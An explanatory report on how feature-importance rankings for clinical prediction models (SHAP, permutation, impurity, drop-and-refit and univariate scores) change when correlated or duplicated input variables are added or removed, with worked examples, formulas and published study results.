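# Whether feature-importance rankings survive changes to the input variables, and how to report them honestly

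## What a feature-importance ranking is

A feature-importance ranking lists a predictive model's input variables in order of how much each one matters to prediction. Medical papers usually print it as a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. In *Interpretable predictive model for deterioration of kidney function*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a model from the records of 23,014 hospital patients in Beijing who had cardiovascular disease alongside excess weight, metabolic problems or kidney disease. It predicts who will lose at least 40 percent of their kidney function or need dialysis or a transplant. NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, ranks first. The discussion describes heart and kidney interactions as "driving kidney function deterioration", so a reader could easily take the top-ranked marker for a sign of the main cause.

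The same paper contains another ranking, which scores the whole list of candidate variables with a shuffling method. In that ranking, left ventricular ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) is first, NT-proBNP second and serum albumin, a blood protein, sixth. In the bar chart, which uses a score called SHAP and a smaller model with eight variables, NT-proBNP is first, albumin second and ejection fraction third. The patients came from the same hospital records both times, but the score and the list of variables differed, so being ranked first means little to a reader who doesn't know both.

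Some papers draw treatment suggestions from a feature-importance chart. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied kidney damage in 1,000 people with type 2 diabetes. They inferred a "potential need for enhanced lipid management strategies" from a SHAP list headed by lipoprotein A. However, the caption of the figure they were describing names the albumin-creatinine ratio and serum creatinine as the strongest features.

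### Features and tree models

A feature is one input variable of a predictive model, such as age or serum creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail). The feature set is all the features used to train the model. Wang and colleagues ended with eight features. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used 333 to predict kidney failure in 3,939 patients.

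Many of these models consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "creatinine above 100?", until each patient lands in a final group, or leaf. Everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. The training algorithm chooses each split by trying features and cut-off values and keeping the combination that makes outcomes within the two groups most uniform. The lack of uniformity is called impurity, and for a numerical outcome it is usually the variance.

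Single trees tend to fit the noise in their training data, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest grows each tree independently on a random resample of the patients, considers only a random subset of features at each split, and averages the trees' results. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. Wang and colleagues used a random survival forest, a variant that predicts the time until an event.

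### Five ways to score a feature

Researchers compute importance scores from a model or a data set in five main ways. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares several of them on two tiny trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. Tree 1 predicts 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and splits on fever first. Tree 2 adds 10 to Tree 1's prediction for anyone with a cough, and splits on cough first. Suppose a quarter of patients have each combination of symptoms and every prediction is exactly right. Fever and cough then matter equally in Tree 1, while cough matters more in Tree 2. The scores below are calculated from these assumptions, with error measured as mean squared error.

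| Score | Tree 1: fever | Tree 1: cough | Tree 2: fever | Tree 2: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Drop-and-refit importance | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1,025 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Univariate score | 400 | 400 | 400 | 625 |

**Impurity importance** adds up, over every split on a feature, the fall in impurity at that split multiplied by the share of patients who reach it. Boosting software calls it gain. It describes only how the trained model behaves on its training data. It is the only score in the table that goes wrong. The order of the splits makes it rank cough above fever in Tree 1, where the two are interchangeable, and below fever in Tree 2, where cough matters more. It also overstates the importance of features with many distinct values. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues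 (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, added a column of random numbers to a model of how much interest apartment listings attract, and the random column scored higher than the number of bedrooms. The score is still in clinical use. *Interpretable machine learning model based on routine metabolic laboratory indices* reports it for a boosting model of advanced kidney disease, where urea ranked first by a wide margin.

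**Permutation importance** is the increase in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients, without retraining the model. The patients should not be from the training data. This score also describes the trained model, and it can be large for a feature with no relation to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a model whose prediction is an irrelevant feature minus an exact copy of it. Before shuffling, the prediction is always zero, so the two features do not affect the error. Shuffling one of them turns the prediction into noise, which raises the squared error from 1 to 3 in the paper's example and gives the irrelevant feature an importance of 2.

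**Drop-and-refit importance**, or LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out), is the error of a model retrained without the feature, minus the error of the full model. It comes closest to describing the data, since it measures what a feature adds to prediction when all the other features are available, though how well it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Ewald and colleagues show that, for the best possible models, a nonzero score means that the feature carries information the other features lack. The method requires one extra round of training per feature.

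**SHAP** starts from single predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features, the payoff is the prediction for one patient, and a coalition S is any subset of features whose values are known. The share of feature i among M features is

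$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where N is the full set of features and f(S) is the prediction to expect when only the features in S are known. The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to that coalition. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the whole sum is an average over orderings.

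For a patient with both fever and cough, Tree 1's expected prediction is 20 before either symptom is known. Knowing about either symptom alone raises it to 40, and knowing about both raises it to 80. Fever therefore contributes 20 if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, which averages to 30. Cough also contributes 30 by the same calculation. The usual SHAP ranking repeats this for every patient and averages the absolute values for each feature. The result describes the trained model's predictions. The calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, so a clear ranking doesn't show that the model is accurate.

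**Univariate scores** measure each feature on its own. Examples are the correlation between a feature and the outcome, and the error of the best constant guess minus the error of a model that has only that feature, which Ewald and colleagues call LOCI (leave-one-covariate-in). These scores describe the data, and adding or removing other features cannot change them. However, they miss information that features provide only in combination. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, each coin alone scores zero even though the pair predicts the outcome perfectly.

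Ewald and colleagues illustrate the choice with a doctor who has a panel of biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which markers have any association with the disease, which ones are needed for the best prediction, or whether a particular set of other markers could replace a given one. No single score covers more than one of these questions. On a data set of 731 days of bicycle rentals, their permutation and LOCO rankings for the same random forest both put temperature, season, humidity and the date in the top six, but in a different order.

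### Four things that can change a ranking

Even when the score is fixed, a ranking can change if the patient sample, random seed, model or feature set changes.

A new sample is the most familiar reason for a ranking to change. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), the ensemble for the Framingham heart study data had many models, each with its own SHAP ranking. Bootstrapping means drawing patients at random with replacement, which imitates recruiting a different group. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the top two features in one model and at the bottom in some others.

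The random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. In a random forest, it determines which patients each tree is trained on and which features each split can use, so two runs with different seeds can rank the features differently even on identical data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares SHAP rankings from 50 models trained on a standard breast cancer data set, whose features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. The largest perimeter and the largest area swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected if their order were random.

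SHAP software can add randomness when it estimates shares by sampling. On a consumer credit data set in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the leading feature for the same person differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs under simple random sampling. On two other data sets, the leading feature stayed the same about 96 percent of the time. This noise is avoidable for tree ensembles because the algorithm Lundberg and colleagues published in 2019 calculates the shares exactly.

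Different types of model may make similar predictions while relying on different features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measures the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both, so lists that share three features score 0.43. When models were retrained with new seeds, the average overlap was 0.80 for a boosting model and 0.76 for a random forest. Between different models the average was only 0.44, and one pair shared a single top-five feature. The overlap between retrained versions of a small neural network was lower still, at 0.38.

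In the kidney study, Wang and colleagues also fitted two regression models to their patients, and neither kept NT-proBNP. Both predicted less well than the forest on held-out patients, with areas under the curve of 0.75 and 0.85 against 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The team had also removed overlapping variables before fitting one of the regressions.

This report is mainly about how rankings change with the feature set. When a variable is added or removed, or joined by a close substitute, the remaining features change places. The other three sources of change matter because they also reorder the ranking. Anyone who adds a variable and retrains has usually changed the random draws as well, and on noisy data the order might have changed without the new variable. For this reason, Parr and colleagues fix the seed when they drop a column, and attribute any change in performance to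 the missing feature. This is sensible but does not fully isolate the feature's effect, because with one fewer column the same seed results in different features being considered at the splits, so the forests still differ by chance.

### Correlated features

Two features are correlated when the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. The usual measure, the correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Altmann's *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* gives the example of predicting heart attacks from a person's weight yesterday and weight today. The trees in a random forest will use the two weights about equally often, so the weights split the importance that either would have had alone.

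Altmann also simulated an outcome that always depended equally on four features, and raised the correlation between two of them in steps to 0.99. In the random forest, the correlated pair rose to an average rank of about 1.5 by permutation importance, against 3.5 for the other two. Drop-and-refit importance fell almost to zero for the pair, because the model could replace either one with the other.

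Clinical data are full of such pairs, partly because doctors order several tests of the same organ. The final eight features of Wang and colleagues include creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and urine protein, which all reflect the state of the kidneys. Some features are also calculated from others. Laboratories calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the standard measure of kidney function, from creatinine, age and sex, yet creatinine and eGFR are both among the three strongest predictors of dialysis in *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model*. Similarly, total protein includes albumin, and a diagnosis of hypertension is based on blood pressure readings.

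Overlap between two variables is harder to spot when only one of them appears in the ranking. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a predictive model for rapid renal function decline*, followed 483 people with IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidney. SHAP ranked biopsy deposits of the antibody fragment lambda first. The pathologists had also stained for a related fragment, kappa. In the training group, lambda was present in 93 percent of patients whose kidneys declined quickly and 63 percent of the rest, and kappa in 90 and 62 percent. The authors had laboratory reasons to focus on lambda and left kappa out of the final model. If they had used kappa instead, it might well have ranked first.

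## Why adding or removing a variable reorders the scores

Zhou and colleagues kept lambda in their kidney model and left out the closely related kappa. If they had kept both, lambda's score would probably have fallen, because most importance scores depend on which other variables the model can use. For idealised data, a short formula gives the size of the fall.

### A worked example

Suppose two features, A and B, are independent of each other and have correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 with an outcome. All the variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We then add near-copies of A, each of which has a correlation of 0.9 with A and with any other copy, and 0.7 with the outcome. Three blood pressure readings from one visit behave roughly like this. Each reading is the patient's underlying pressure plus a separate error, and none is more accurate than the others.

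For normally distributed data, the best possible prediction is a weighted sum of the features, with weights known as coefficients. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that the permutation importance of feature j is then

$$I(X_j) = 2\,a_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$$

where a_j is the feature's coefficient. The 2 comes from the shuffling, which replaces each patient's value with that of an unrelated patient. The prediction moves by a_j times the difference between the two values, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance.

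They also worked out the coefficient for the case where p features all have correlation c with one another and t with the outcome:

$$a = \frac{t}{1-c+pc}$$

The formula holds because a feature's correlation with the outcome equals its own coefficient plus c times the sum of the others. If all p coefficients equal a, then t = a + (p − 1)ca, and solving for a gives the fraction above. Each extra copy adds c to the denominator, so every coefficient in the group shrinks.

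For the feature set {A, one copy, B}, the calculation goes like this:

1. The group has p = 2 members, so A and the copy each have a coefficient of 0.7 / (1 − 0.9 + 1.8) = 0.7 / 1.9 = 0.368. B is independent of both and keeps its coefficient of 0.5.
2. A's permutation importance is 2 × 0.368² = 0.27, and B's is 2 × 0.5² = 0.50.
3. In a linear model, a patient's SHAP value for a feature is the coefficient times the distance of the patient's value from the average, a formula that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives for the version of SHAP that most software uses. For these variables the average distance is √(2/π), or about 0.798. The mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0.29 for A and 0.40 for B.
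4. Drop-and-refit importance can be measured as a loss of R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. Here R² is the sum of each coefficient times that feature's correlation with the outcome, which is 2 × 0.368 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.766. After A is removed, the copy and B explain 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. The loss is 0.026.
5. The Shapley share of R² is the average gain in R² when a feature enters the model, taken over all possible orders of entry. Statisticians know it as LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, and *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that the two calculations are equivalent. A adds 0.49 if it enters before its copy and 0.026 if it enters after, so its share is 0.258. B adds 0.25 whenever it enters.
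6. The univariate score, here the squared correlation with the outcome, is 0.7² = 0.49 for A.

The table gives A's score in three feature sets. Every copy has the same score as A.

| Score | A in {A, B} | A in {A, one copy, B} | A in {A, two copies, B} | B in all three | When B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.125 | 0.50 | With one copy or more |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.40 | With one copy or more |
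| Drop-and-refit loss of R² | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.25 | With one copy or more |
| Shapley share of R² | 0.49 | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.25 | With two copies |
| Squared correlation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Never |

The copies hardly improve the predictions. The model explains 74 percent of the variance without them, 76.6 percent with one and 77.5 percent with two, because averaging several noisy readings gives a slightly better estimate of the underlying quantity. Yet the top feature changes under four of the five scores. The oddest change is in the Shapley share of R², where B ranks last of three features with one copy and first of four with two.

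Permutation importance falls faster than SHAP because it depends on the square of the coefficient. With ten copies, A's coefficient is a tenth of its original value and its permutation importance a hundredth. The two scores still produce the same order because all the variables here have the same variance.

B can overtake A even when the copy is not very close to A. Suppose there is one copy, and its correlation with the outcome is still 0.7. B passes A on drop-and-refit importance once the correlation between A and the copy exceeds 0.32, and on permutation importance and SHAP once it exceeds 0.40. Many pairs of routine clinical measurements are at least that closely correlated. B passes A on the Shapley share of R² only when the correlation between A and the copy exceeds 0.96.

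This matters when people use a ranking to shorten a list of variables. An analyst who computes permutation importance once, on A, two copies of A, and B, and keeps only the top feature will keep B, even though B explains 25 percent of the variance on its own and A explains 49 percent. Deleting the lowest-ranked feature, recomputing the scores and repeating avoids this mistake. A's score rises from 0.125 to 0.27 and then to 0.98, and B is deleted next.

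Gregorutti and colleagues recommend this recomputation for the same reason. Their similar example has two strong features correlated at 0.9, four somewhat weaker independent features, and several irrelevant ones. At first the strong pair ranks below all four independent features. Once the procedure deletes one of the pair, the other moves to the top, whereas without recomputation it would stay in fifth place. Another remedy is to score correlated features as a group. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) reports that the score of a positively correlated group exceeds the sum of its members' scores.

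### A copy that carries no extra information

In the example so far, each copy predicts the outcome as well as A does. Now suppose the copy is A plus random noise unrelated to the outcome, such as a value that a clerk rounded or a device recorded badly. Its correlation with A is still 0.9, but its correlation with the outcome falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best model gives A a coefficient of 0.7 and the copy a coefficient of zero, because A already contains everything the copy can contribute.

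The scores now disagree about A, about the copy and about which feature comes first.

| Score in {A, noisy copy, B} | A | Noisy copy | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 | A, B, copy |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.56 | 0 | 0.40 | A, B, copy |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | B, A, copy |
| Drop-and-refit loss of R² | 0.093 | 0 | 0.25 | B, A, copy |
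| Shapley share of R² | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A, B, copy |
| Squared correlation | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | A, copy, B |

Adding a noisy copy of A to the model does not change A's permutation importance, but it lowers A's drop-and-refit importance from 0.49 to 0.093. Both results are correct. The model relies entirely on A, but a model refit without A could still recover most of the accuracy from the copy.

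SHAP appears twice in the table because there are two ways to calculate the prediction when only some features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from random patients, whatever the known values are. The conditional version, also called observational, fills them in with values typical of patients who share the known ones. If only the noisy copy is known, the conditional version estimates A from it, so the expected prediction moves by 0.63 times the copy's value. If A is already known, the copy adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives the copy a share of 0.315 times its value, or a mean absolute share of 0.25, although its coefficient in the model is zero.

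The conditional and interventional versions give the same result only when the features are independent. With a noisy copy in the model, software using the conditional version would rank B first and software using the interventional version would rank A first, for the same model and patients. The choice matters less in the first table, where the copies are equally informative. With one copy, A scores 0.31 under the conditional version and 0.29 under the interventional version. With two copies, it scores 0.22 and 0.20. B ranks first in both cases.

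*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute among specialists about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation, because it gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur in real patients. If a model uses two weights taken a day apart, the interventional calculation will pair 50 kilograms one day with 110 the next, and nobody has checked the model's predictions for such a person. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) adds that the conditional version is substantially harder to compute, even for linear models.

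For a medical reader, the risk of false discovery probably matters more than computing time. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) reports a simulation in which the outcome depended on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. A global score built on conditional Shapley values gave the irrelevant feature a clearly nonzero importance, using gradient boosting models and 10,000 observations in each of 100 repetitions. Arithmetic gives the same result. When the irrelevant feature enters first, it explains 0.6² = 36 percent of the variance that the relevant one explains. When it enters second, it adds nothing, so its share of the credit is the average, 18 percent. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Shapley shares of variance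 and calls it undesirable.

### What the learning algorithm adds

The formulas describe the best possible model, but real models come from an algorithm and a finite sample. If two features are nearly interchangeable, the data provide little basis for choosing how to divide the coefficient between them. In the first example, a model with A and B explains 74 percent of the variance, and adding the copy raises this by only 2.6 percentage points. A model can therefore use A, the copy or both and predict about equally well. Which it uses depends largely on the algorithm.

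**Random forests** give A and its copy similar scores because each split can use only a random subset of the features. A is often unavailable, and the copy is used instead. With ten features and three candidates per split, at least one of the two is available at 53 percent of splits, and at seven out of eight of those only one is. The algorithm therefore seldom compares them directly.

Gregorutti and colleagues checked their formula on forests of 1,000 trees. They varied the correlation between two features, averaged the permutation importance over 100 simulations, and found that it followed the formula's curve. They had no proof that permutation importance must follow the formula when features are correlated.

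The number of candidate features per split also affects the size of the scores. *Random Forests* (2008) reports that raising this number from 14 to 100 more than doubled the permutation importance on simulated data with 200 features. Two forests trained on the same patients with different settings can therefore give a feature very different scores, so reports should list the settings next to the ranking.

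With impurity importance, duplicating one feature can also change the scores of unrelated features. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) analyses the effect of adding a fully redundant feature to a forest. The total score stays the same and the original feature's score falls, though not simply by half. Other features' scores may rise if those features are more informative once the duplicated feature is known, and the rest fall.

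The lasso is a regression method that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which makes many of them exactly zero. It tends to keep one feature from a correlated set and discard the others. As the penalty falls from a high starting value, features enter the model one at a time.

Suppose that in one sample of 100 patients A has a correlation of 0.70 with the outcome and its copy has 0.67. Chance alone produces a gap this large in roughly one sample in three. A enters first and accounts for most of what the copy could explain. B then enters when the penalty reaches 0.50, and the copy only at 0.40. At any penalty between those two values, the lasso keeps A and B and drops the copy. In another sample the copy has the higher correlation, and A gets a coefficient of zero. If the gap between the two correlations is smaller than 0.02, the second member of the pair enters before B.

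Faletto and Bien (2022) proved a version of this in *Cluster Stability Selection* for a setting where two features are noisy measurements of the same hidden variable and a third, independent feature has a slightly weaker effect. With large samples, the lasso first selects one of the two measurements, each with probability close to one half, and then selects the independent feature.

This result means that stability selection can rank a weaker feature above two better predictors. Stability selection is a popular method that runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and ranks each feature by how often it is selected. The weaker independent feature approaches a selection rate of 100 percent, while the two better predictors approach 50 percent each. Earlier researchers described this as correlated variables splitting the vote. The proof covers only cases where the hidden variable is a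 little stronger than the independent feature. However, the same problem appeared in a simulation with ten measurements of one hidden variable, where many weak features were selected more often than any of the ten.

**Gradient boosting** often concentrates importance on one feature of a correlated set. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) attribute this to building the trees in sequence, with each tree fitting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on A, it removes part of the signal that A shares with its copy. According to Caraker and colleagues, A then fits the remaining errors slightly better than the copy does, so later trees choose A again, and over hundreds of trees a chance first choice becomes a large difference in importance. They call this first-mover bias.

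Their simplest derivation does not quite establish the claim that an arbitrary difference between features grows. It assumes that the outcome is A plus noise and that each step fits a single feature and adds a fraction of the fit to the model. After the first step, the possible improvement from A is 1/c² times the improvement from the copy, or 1.23 times when their correlation c is 0.9. But the outcome depends on A alone, so this advantage is real, and it was the same size before the first step.

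For two equally good features, the same arithmetic spreads importance across both. In the first example, if each step adds a tenth of the fit, then after a first step on A the remaining error has a covariance of 0.630 with A and 0.637 with its copy. The next step therefore uses the copy, and the two features alternate. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the concentration of importance on one feature in real boosting models to details that the calculation omits: trees split at thresholds, the first split in a tree affects which later splits are useful, and many boosting models give each tree only a random subset of the features.

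The main evidence is an experiment that simulated a group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9 and measured how much of the group's total importance went to its top feature. An even division would give 20 percent. In a single boosting model, this share grew steadily as trees were added. When models were instead trained independently and their scores averaged, with the total number of trees kept the same, the share stayed flat. The comparison was repeated 50 times.

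Another of their tests compared a very large boosting model, with about 15,000 trees, against an average of 30 models that differed only in their random seeds. They measured how uneven the scores were within each group by dividing the standard deviation of the members' scores by their mean.

| Correlation within groups | Unevenness, one very large model | Unevenness, average of 30 models |
|---|---|---|
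| 0 | 0.170 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.169 |
| 0.7 | 0.213 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 0.258 | 0.180 |
| 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.159 |

The large model also made worse predictions, which could explain some of the difference, but poor fit alone can't account for the pattern. Its predictions were worse at every level of correlation, including zero, where its scores were no more uneven than those of the averaged models. The experiment is good evidence that long sequences of trees concentrate importance among correlated features, but weaker evidence about why.

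The effect of adding a copy of A depends on which of these algorithms produced the ranking. In a random forest, A and the copy both lose importance, and B may overtake them. With the lasso or boosting, A may stay where it was while the copy ranks near the bottom, or the copy may take A's place. Rerunning the algorithm with a new sample or seed can swap A and the copy.

### When a feature needs its partner

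Adding a feature can also raise the scores of others, and removing one can reduce them to zero. The extreme case is the earlier exclusive-or example with two coin flips. In a model with both coins, each coin has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25. Shuffling the first coin's values makes this model wrong half the time and raises its squared error from 0 to 0.5. A model retrained without the first coin can only guess 0.5 for everyone, so its squared error is 0.25.

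If we remove the second coin from the data, the first coin no longer helps at all. The best model predicts 0.5 for everyone, and all of the first coin's scores drop to zero, even though the coin and its role in the outcome haven't changed. If the model also contained a weak but independent third feature, that feature would move from last place to first.

Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023), in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, use the exclusive-or to prove that adding a feature can increase another's importance. Their score, a Shapley value based on how strongly the outcome depends on each set of features, gives the first coin 0 on its own and 1/2 once the second coin is available. In the first example, the squared correlation was the only score that the copies left unchanged, because it is computed from one feature at a time. For the same reason, univariate scores cannot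 distinguish either coin from noise, as *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* points out.

Pure exclusive-or relationships are rare in medicine, but milder forms of dependence between features have similar effects. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) consider an outcome that occurs if the first of three yes-or-no features and at least one of the other two are present. They score the features by Shapley shares of mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing some features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The first feature scores 0.65 and the other two score 0.15 each.

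When Catav and colleagues add three duplicates of the first feature, its score falls to 0.15 and the other two rise to 0.18, making them the most important features. The other two are more informative when the first feature is already known, and with four copies of it in the data, at least one usually enters before them. If the first feature is deleted instead, the same calculation gives the other two 0.10 each.

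Two useful features can also raise each other's permutation importance without interacting, in an ordinary weighted sum. Gregorutti and colleagues show that this happens when the features are negatively correlated. Suppose features C and D each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and −0.5 with each other. On its own, C has a permutation importance of 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, below B's 0.50. When we add D to the model, the formula gives C a coefficient of 0.4 / (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.8 and a permutation importance of 1.28, well above B's.

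C and D both push the outcome up, but patients with a high C tend to have a low D. Without D in the model, the low D hides part of C's effect. Drop-and-refit importance shows the same reversal. Adding D raises C's score from 0.16 to 0.48, while B's stays at 0.25.

### When a change of order is correct

Researchers disagree about whether a feature's importance score should fall when a duplicate of that feature is added. Catav and colleagues think it depends on what the score is for. An engineer who wants to understand a particular model needs to know which features that model uses. For a scientist studying a disease, genes with almost identical expression are equally important because they carry the same information about the disease.

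They give the example of a scientist who suspects a certain mechanism and therefore measures many of the proteins involved in it. Shapley-based scores would then make each protein look less important purely because the scientist had measured so many. This is a strong objection to reading such a ranking as a list of findings about disease, because the ranking partly reflects which tests someone chose to run.

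Pries and colleagues, by contrast, consider the fall when a feature is duplicated a natural property of a good score, because they hold that information loses value once it becomes common knowledge. Under their method, a feature that fully determines the outcome scores 1, and adding an exact copy gives each a score of 1/2. They also prove that adding a copy never increases the original's score.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that whether such a change is a distortion depends on the purpose of the score. In their example of a house-price model, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Someone who wants to know what each feature adds beyond the others should discount both, but someone who only wants to know which features help predict the price has no reason to, since either one works well. The researchers propose that any importance score should, at minimum, be zero exactly when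 a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features.

That requirement rules out the credit that conditional SHAP gives to the noisy copy, but it is less helpful with near-duplicates. Drop-and-refit gives A and its equally good copy an importance of 0.026 each, which satisfies the requirement even though together they explain more than half of the variance. If the copy were exact, neither feature would add anything to the other and both would have to score zero, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the rest.

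Redefining the score cannot remove its dependence on the feature set without some other loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss a proposal by Verdinelli and Wasserman to ignore correlations between features, so that the importance in a linear model is the squared coefficient. In the first example, however, adding a copy changes the coefficient. A's squared coefficient falls from 0.49 to 0.14, so B, with 0.25, ranks first.

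Catav and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the largest gain in accuracy it provides when added to any subset of the others. Duplicating a feature doesn't change this score, so A's score, measured in R², stays at 0.49 however many copies appear. But the score can still depend on which other variables are present. Each coin in the exclusive-or example scores 1 when its partner is in the data and 0 when it isn't.

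A context-dependent score should therefore produce some reordering, and a ranking that never changed would miss real information. A clinic that already records the copy would lose only 2.6 percentage points of explained variance by not measuring A, so a low score for A is right for deciding which tests to order. But that score would be badly misleading as evidence that A has little to do with the disease, because A alone still explains almost half of the variation in the outcome.

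## What happened when researchers changed the inputs

The formulas in the last section imply that deleting a feature should not change the order of the rest when the features are independent, but should reorder them when they overlap. Researchers have tested both predictions on patient data and on simulated data, where they know the right answer.

### Simulated data

Early simulations of correlated features seemed to disagree. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), Strobl and colleagues simulated twelve features, with correlations of 0.9 among the first four. Each unit of the first two features added 5 to the outcome, each unit of the third added 2, and the fourth had no effect. Two other features were independent and had effects of −5. Random forests favoured the correlated group because its features can replace one another in splits. The fourth feature moves together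 with the three that have effects, so its correlation with the outcome works out at 0.79, compared with −0.36 for an independent feature with an effect of −5. This makes it an excellent replacement when a split cannot use those three.

Toloşi and Lengauer found in *Classification with correlated features* (2011) that the weight of each feature in a correlated group shrank as the group grew. This happened in random forests, two versions of the lasso and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap). They concluded that this effect produces misleading importance rankings.

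The two results are compatible. In the 2008 simulation, most of the correlated features had effects of their own, so their correlation made each a better predictor. In the other case, the features in a group contain much the same information and split the importance between them, as A and its copies did.

Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, simulated 10,000 patients with 20 independent features whose effects were proportional to the numbers 1 to 20. They labelled a patient positive if the weighted total passed a threshold. They trained random forests on 100 bootstrap samples and averaged the feature ranks. Then they degraded the data by repeatedly halving either the number of patients or the number of features, removing the most important features first.

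Removing either features or patients made the predictions worse, but only removing patients disturbed the ranking much. When Lee and colleagues removed features, the rest kept nearly the same order even in models with an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.6 and 0.7. When they removed patients, the order held up until the AUC fell to about 0.8 and then deteriorated quickly. In one comparison, a forest with only ten features had an AUC of 0.62, and features ranked next to each other still had clearly different scores. A forest trained on only ten patients had a slightly higher AUC, 0.68, but its scores did not separate neighbouring features.

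Poor accuracy does not by itself invalidate a ranking, at least when the features are independent, which real clinical features rarely are. It matters whether the model is weak because it lacks features or because it was trained on too few patients.

### One deletion from 1,936 features

The most dramatic published result comes from *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* (Oka and Takefuji, 2026), which used public data on 705 breast cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American project that catalogued the molecular features of tumours. The data contain 1,936 features per patient. The task was to predict which patients had died by the last follow-up, and 94 had.

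The researchers ranked the features with seven methods. For each method, they recorded the top 20, deleted the first feature, and ran the method again on the remaining 1,935. They then compared places 2 to 20 of the old list with places 1 to 19 of the new one. A method counted as "Consistent" only if the two lists had the same features in the same order, which is the strictest form of the remove-the-top-feature test.

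Two methods passed, and both score each feature separately. The first ranks features by their variance, which gene researchers call highly variable gene selection. The second uses Spearman correlation, the correlation between the patients' ranks on a feature and their ranks on the outcome. The other five failed, including principal component analysis, which replaces the features with weighted sums that capture the main patterns of variation in the data. Oka and Takefuji ranked features by adding up the sizes of their weights in these sums.

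The third column below shows how many of the 19 features remained after the deletion, based on a comparison of the published lists.

| Method | Ranks features by | Kept, out of 19 | Accuracy | Deaths detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Size of coefficient | 17 | 0.881 | 20% |
| Lasso | Size of coefficient | 18 | 0.877 | 15% |
| Random forest | Impurity importance | 9 | 0.880 | 20% |
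| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | Gain | 4 | 0.881 | 19% |
| Principal components | Sum of weights | 8 | 0.877 | 11% |
| Variance ranking | Variance | 19, same order | 0.886 | 23% |
| Spearman correlation | Size of correlation | 19, same order | 0.880 | 19% |

In the random forest, the gene IL33 went from 20th place to first. XGBoost replaced 15 of its 19 features.

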